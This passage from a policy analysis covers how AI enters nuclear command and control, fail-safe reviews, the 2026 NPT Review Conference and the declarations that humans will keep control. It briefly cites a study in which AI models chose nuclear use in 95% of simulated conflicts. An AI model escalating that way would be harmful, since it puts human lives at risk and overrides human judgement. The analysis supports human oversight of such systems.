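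The study's other main concern is the people who operate, protect and support nuclear forces. Phones and online services record what people do, and companies collect and trade much of this data. A hostile state could use it to identify people with nuclear duties and try to deceive, distract or pressure many of them at once. Governments already screen these staff for doubtful loyalty or judgement and for anything that would expose them to blackmail. But Shaw and colleagues argue that screeners can no longer safely assume a person's weaknesses are independent of what an adversary does. They compare today's staff with one author's father, an Air Force meteorologist posted to Montana in 1969, who made at most one catalogue order a year and was very hard for a foreign intelligence service to observe.

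All this is plausible, but interviews can only show what experts fear, and the study doesn't estimate how often such attacks happen or how likely they are to work. Most of its examples come from elections, commerce and conventional war. The most relevant is Ukraine's drone attack on five Russian air bases in June 2025, which reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. The attack, which took place after the interviews, supports the experts' general point that cheap technology can threaten nuclear forces, but it is not evidence that anyone has deceived a leader about a nuclear attack. The choice of interviewees also matters, since most were American, none was listed with a Russian institution, and several had close ties to NTI, including Moniz, Browne and Rothrock, who also helped to pay for the study.

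The interviewees also saw benefits, above all in early warning. More sensors, and software that combines their data, could reduce false alarms and give leaders more confidence that a warning is real. Because the software would have to be trained on synthetic data, the study calls for standards for producing and testing that data, and suggests that rival states could even discuss these standards with each other. It also suggests running several distinct models and combining their outputs by vote. This would protect against a mistake made by only one model, but less well against an error in synthetic data that all the models were trained on.

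Other ideas concern verification, a major weakness of promises of human control. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a state could use one to show a rival that the alert status of its forces has not changed. Nobody has done this for an arsenal, and a proof about alert status would not show how carefully an officer reads a machine's report.

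The study makes two recommendations, both to the US Congress, and none of the three requests to governments that recur in this debate. The first is to create a national commission on nuclear security and new technology, modelled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission would use the classified fail-safe review as one of its inputs. The second is to create new bodies to bring private companies into nuclear security, including an accelerator modelled on a Pentagon agency. The study warns that commercial AI is unreliable and can fail unpredictably, but it also calls for the United States to adopt commercial technology more quickly across its nuclear enterprise. These positions are in some tension, and are compatible only if someone checks the technology before it goes into use.

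### Reviews for systems that contain AI

Isabelle Williams, who co-wrote the study, proposed such a check in an article that NTI published in September 2026, calling for fail-safe reviews that take account of AI in all countries with nuclear weapons. She writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting around the nuclear enterprise, while governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. Developers of advanced models generally lack knowledge of nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models. In her view, human control means little if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI.

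Williams names three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold. The first is that systems behave largely as designed. Engineers can specify what a coded lock should do and test whether it does it, but they cannot specify a machine-learning model's behaviour as exactly. The second is that human judgement remains central to decisions. Automation bias can undermine that judgement even where the rules require an officer to approve each warning. The third is that tests can adequately validate a technology before use. This is especially doubtful for attack warning, because the tests too must rely on synthetic data.

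A review that addressed this would need a different method, one that traces where AI enters the information that reaches a leader, including through ordinary intelligence reports, and observes how officers behave when the software is wrong. Reviews would also have to happen much more often than the two American ones, which were about thirty years apart, because a supplier may replace a model within months.

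Other writers agree that a human in the loop is too weak a standard. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI do not adequately address the new routes to nuclear escalation, including AI-enabled decision support. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, proposes borrowing from the regulation of civil nuclear power. States would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch and judge their command systems against it. This would give reviewers something definite to measure, but it is hard to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, particularly if an adversary is trying to cause it.

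Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank in Washington, argues for using more AI. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) agrees that a computer must never decide to use nuclear weapons, but he wants the Pentagon to build models that predict how an adversary would respond to different American actions. In his example, a model estimates the response to a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can.

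The argument depends on that "if". Human planners also guess at an enemy's reactions, often badly, so the fair comparison is with their record, not with perfect foresight. But there are almost no cases to compare, since no nuclear power has fought the kind of war Peters describes. Nobody can therefore know whether 10% is a better estimate than 30%, and a commander under pressure might give the figure too much weight. Peters himself mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. His proposal would satisfy a promise of human control over the decision, but a review of the kind Williams wants would still have to examine it closely.

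Some uses of AI need less caution. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, identifies opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and recommends leaving critical judgements to people. Reviewers can check a maintenance forecast against later equipment failures, but they have no comparable way to check a forecast of nuclear escalation.

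### What a secret review can achieve

The obvious objection to fail-safe reviews is that a state reviewing itself in secret gives other states little assurance. The state under review chooses the reviewers, decides what they may see and can ignore their advice, while its rivals learn at most that a review took place.

NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* presents it as an advantage that reviews, unlike arms control, do not need negotiation or agreement among states. NTI and its partner networks add that reviews need no treaty or verification either. Reviews can still improve safety under these conditions. If Russia fixes a fault in its warning system, Americans are safer whether or not they hear about it, and Russia has its own reasons to want the fault fixed. The lack of verification is a bigger problem if the aim is to build trust, because a government that has found nothing,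 or has not looked, can make the same public statement as one that has carried out a thorough review.

Berghofer proposes that states publish how they review their systems but keep the findings secret, much as France describes its controls in law. Britain and France could submit papers on their safeguards to the NPT Review Conference, and the three Western powers could brief their NATO allies in confidence. Outsiders could then judge whether the reviews were independent and how often they took place, but not whether their conclusions were sound.

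Some states without nuclear weapons worry instead that the nuclear powers will offer risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer calls the concern "not unfounded" but argues that states can pursue both. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states, seems to agree, since in its 2025 working paper it called on the nuclear-weapon states to review their fail-safe mechanisms regularly. The content of the reviews still gives the sceptics some support. The Kirkpatrick committee had to assess whether American weapons would work when ordered as well as whether they would stay unused otherwise, and a government could carry out every recommendation of such a review without giving up any warheads.

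## 2026: the appeal to the five states and their answers

In February 2026 NTI, the EASLG, the APLN, the European Leadership Network and the Grandview Institution in Beijing jointly called on all countries with nuclear weapons to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use. Their appeal, which the European Leadership Network published as *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), says this "could" include internal fail-safe reviews. The signatories also wanted the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe, timed for the NPT Review Conference that opened in April.

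The appeal contains one sentence on AI, a warning that its use in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. It includes no request for a joint pledge of human control, and the phrase "human control" does not appear in it. The mild wording would have let a government join the statement without promising to review anything, which made agreement easier but would also have made it less valuable.

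The list of 75 signatories is more impressive than the request. It includes Ren Libo, Grandview's president; Amit Sharma, a former head of the command that manages India's nuclear forces; Jehangir Karamat, a former chief of the Pakistani army; and former heads of the American and British armed forces. The list is weakest on Russia. The only signatory listed under that country is Aleksandra Khramova, an independent researcher who is also listed under Greece. Ivanov, who helped lead the 2023 appeal, did not sign.

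### The Review Conference

The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. There is no public sign that the five states issued a joint text there on fail-safe or AI. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet on the human in the loop, reviewed two months later, lists promises by individual governments and groups of governments, but none by all five.

The five states spent much of the conference disagreeing. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), the US delegation concentrated on China's nuclear build-up and said it had proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, answered that China had "no interest" in the talks, which it saw as a way for Washington to pass the burden of disarmament to others. China and Russia urged the United States to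 keep to New START's expired limits for another year. After the conference, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the conditions for a serious strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking".

The conference failed mainly over Iran. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, withheld the eight-page draft outcome document on the last day because he saw no consensus. He mentioned difficulties with more than one section but singled out a paragraph saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats quoted anonymously in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites had been removed. Because Viet never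 put the draft forward, nothing in it about AI became an agreed position.

This was the third Review Conference in a row to end without an outcome document. That does not explain why the five states stayed silent, because they could have issued their own statement without consensus among 130 states. They had issued a declaration in January 2022, months before a Review Conference that also failed, and it remained in place afterward.

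### What the governments said separately

The individual declarations went better. By mid-2026 all five governments had said in some form that people would keep control of nuclear weapons, and three of them did so in national reports to the Review Conference. China's most recent text is an arms control white paper of November 2025. Britain still relied on its promises of 2022 and its endorsement of the 2024 summit document. The Arms Control Association quotes the four newer texts:

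| Text | What the government promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, national report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Which steps in informing the president need a person |
| France, national report, 2026 | Recalls the August 2022 commitment to human control of all critical actions | Which actions are critical |
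| Russia, national report, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership | Whether any particular step needs a person |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | People take "the ultimate responsibility" and all relevant weapons systems stay under human control | Whether this covers software that warns or advises |

The Trump administration's text kept the main promise of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review in slightly different words, which suggests that the policy doesn't depend on one party. The 2022 promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The new version drops those words, so one officer at the end of an otherwise automated warning chain might now satisfy the promise. But the words "in all cases" seem to strengthen it by ruling out an exception for emergencies. The drafters may not have intended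 either change.

Russia's statement is its most specific so far, though its earlier ones were vague, and the English wording comes from an unofficial machine translation. The statement covers the whole field of nuclear weapons, but "a decisive role" is a loose standard. Even the Soviet Perimeter system could meet it, because it left the last decision to duty officers.

The Chinese sentence covers weapons systems in general, and its stated purpose is to prevent "unauthorized actions", which is close to the concern behind fail-safe reviews. But responsibility differs from control, since a leader can be responsible for a launch ordered because of a false alarm that no officer checked. That launch would not clearly breach the Chinese or Russian text, but under the American and French texts, one could at least ask who had checked the alarm.

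India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan has told the UN that it supports the principle and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association describes the result as a "broad but loose consensus", which seems right. The request that each state declare human control has largely succeeded among the five states, though NTI cannot show that its advocacy caused this. To make a joint declaration, the five would have to agree on a wording, and they are most likely to all sign the narrowest one.

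### NTI turns to Washington and Beijing

On 11 May, while the Review Conference was still under way, NTI's chief executive, Wormuth, argued that the coming summit between Trump and Xi could strengthen American security and reduce nuclear and biological risks. The two leaders met on 14 and 15 May. Trump said afterwards that he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response, but that China had made no commitments.

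In September NTI published a poll to show that American voters would support such cooperation. YouGov conducted it for NTI and ReThink Media. NTI's headline figure was that 85% of registered voters supported working with China to reduce the risks of AI. Nearly 80% said it was in the interest of US national security to work with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI development and bioterrorism. NTI reports that both majorities crossed party lines. But neither figure measures support for a particular nuclear policy, such as a fail-safe review or a joint declaration. NTI also had an interest in the result, because it was already promoting this cooperation.

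The same month, Isabelle Williams wrote *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative paper for governments without nuclear weapons. She based it on interviews with nuclear policy experts from around the world. One of its six options is for governments to start talks on voluntary, non-binding transparency standards at the P5's nuclear test sites. NTI therefore still saw a use for the five as a group, at least on testing.

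The most substantial of these efforts was NTI's third dialogue with Chinese experts on fail-safe, held in Beijing on 9 and 10 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* describes the talks with Chinese experts and former officials, which NTI ran with Grandview and the APLN. Wormuth led an American team that included Dean, Williams and Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance. The participants worked on principles for fail-safe reviews and compared views on what new risks AI might bring and how fail-safe practices could adapt.

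Shared principles could be useful even if every review stays secret, because others could then ask a government whether its review met them. However, all the participants spoke in a personal capacity, and NTI announced no agreed text. The talks were still at an early stage, and Wormuth called fail-safe a possible "starting point" for American and Chinese efforts to reduce nuclear risk.

### Shenzhen

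Ten days after the Beijing dialogue opened, Trump, Xi and Putin were due to meet in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before, Williams wrote that NTI hoped all three countries would commit to "meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions", agree on senior channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk, and conduct periodic fail-safe reviews. NTI also hoped the United States and China would improve their crisis communications and start talks on notifying each other of ballistic missile tests.

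Unlike the February appeal, this request included human control and was addressed to only three states, leaving out Britain and France. The phrase "meaningful human control" was also an awkward choice for a text that Putin would have to accept, since Russia had told the UN in 2024 that it opposed using the term in international agreements. Williams did advise readers to keep their expectations modest.

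Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

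These two sentences describe different promises. Requiring a person in any military decision made by AI would reach far beyond nuclear weapons, to drones and air defences. The narrower promise, to require a person before a major operation, would cover a nuclear launch but adds little to what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in either sentence, or the warnings and briefings on which a leader would act.

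It's also unclear how firm the agreement is. The Reuters report includes no Chinese confirmation and no text of the agreement. Trump's account was vaguer, saying only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement, by contrast, was a sentence that both governments had agreed on. Until China confirms the new agreement, it is safest to treat it as an American official's account of a conversation.

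The meeting with Putin did produce a text, a declaration of four short points that the three presidents approved and Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last point, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The declaration contains nothing on AI, human control or fail-safe reviews.

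Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the promised dialogue has no timetable. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin's First Trilateral* (2026), Michael Froman, the council's president, thought that "optics took precedence over substance".

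By NTI's own measure, the result was a little better than that. Williams had written that a commitment by the leaders to start such dialogues, with clear directives to their officials, would be significant. The leaders made that commitment. No directives have been made public, although China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. China's position may also have shifted. Xi's published remarks did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though its omission from one speech is weak evidence that China has dropped it.

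### What a working commitment would contain

If the dialogue takes place and turns to AI, officials will need to discuss something more precise than human control in general. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine in November 2026, argues that human authority over a launch will mean little unless cooperative agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards. The association's other work in 2026 identifies several dangers that such safeguards would have to address.

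One concern is that software narrows a leader's choices. The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI will shorten the time for judgement and that commanders may receive algorithm-generated menus of options. A working commitment could require staff to prepare some options without the software. It could also revive the 2021 sample declaration under which AI must always offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones.

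Joining nuclear and conventional command systems, as the Pentagon plans to do, creates another danger. An enemy that hacked the shared network to disrupt a conventional operation might appear to be attacking the nuclear arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* adds that badly configured software, meant mainly for conventional forces, could even cause accidental nuclear use. The obvious safeguard is to keep the systems separate, but the Pentagon would have to change its plans, and no declaration so far calls for this.

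The same remarks describe language models as too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Because the models change so quickly, a ban based on their current faults might soon look outdated. Shanahan's proposal to require analysts to disclose when they have used a language model would remain useful for longer.

Other governments could check very little of this from outside. The missile notifications on Williams's list are an exception, because each side can see the other's tests and would notice one it had not been told about. The notifications don't directly involve AI, but they would reduce the number of unexpected launches that a warning system, automated or not, has to interpret. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China.

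### Whether the five are the right forum

The case for the P5 begins with the NPT, under which the five have obligations that India, Pakistan and Israel never accepted. A joint statement would address the treaty's other members, which a private understanding between Trump and Xi cannot do. It would also include Britain and France, which are committed to the broader wording of 2022. The five have a precedent from January 2022, when their leaders adopted a common sentence despite agreeing on little else.

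The P5 process is poorly suited to anything more, however. Officials of the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026 without announcing it, and none of their governments has publicly described what they discussed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that such sessions are infrequent and have never involved heads of state, and that many experts consider the format insufficient. In April France, which holds the chair, had announced an agenda of strategic risks, fissile material, the nuclear test ban and talks on strategic stability. AI could fit under strategic risks, but the French foreign minister didn't mention it. On 1 May, France, Britain and the United States, again without China and Russia, proposed that the five discuss how to monitor nuclear tests.

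Some of these faults could be fixed. The Arms Control Association's *The Potential of the P5 Process*, written when Britain was about to take the chair, proposed nine or ten meetings a year. It blamed the lack of progress on long disputes about timing, venue, agenda and rank, which it described as an excuse to avoid more intensive talks. If that is right, more meetings would not help unless the governments wanted them.

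A less obvious objection is that the P5 process may get in the way of better talks. The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* says China has presented its participation as an adequate substitute for discussing security directly with the United States. This objection weakened somewhat later in 2026, when American and Chinese officials met quietly to discuss US allegations of Chinese nuclear testing and the two countries' presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen.

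The channel between Washington and Beijing is faster. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, whereas the next Review Conference is years away. Perry World House is designing its new project on AI and nuclear weapons largely around what these two governments might accept. But the channel leaves out Russia, and it is easily broken. China held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

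None of these forums includes India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The omission of India and Pakistan is the most worrying because they fought in May 2025. The Arms Control Association reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute believes India went from no warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2025 to twelve a year later. India and Pakistan have already endorsed human control, so they could adopt a P5 text afterwards without changing their policy. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly sign anything about them.

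The five states seem better able to record an agreement than to negotiate one. A short joint declaration of human control would not require any of them to go beyond what it has already said. The main obstacle is that they may be unwilling to be seen agreeing while they accuse one another of nuclear testing and wrecking arms control. The joint statement on fail-safe that NTI requested in February is harder, because every government except the American one would be endorsing a practice it has not publicly adopted. China may have the most reason to consider it. The Stockholm institute finds that China is developing the ability to launch on warning and has begun to keep some missiles in silos at higher readiness. The low alert that Zhu counted among China's safeguards is therefore becoming less dependable, just as its warning systems become more important.
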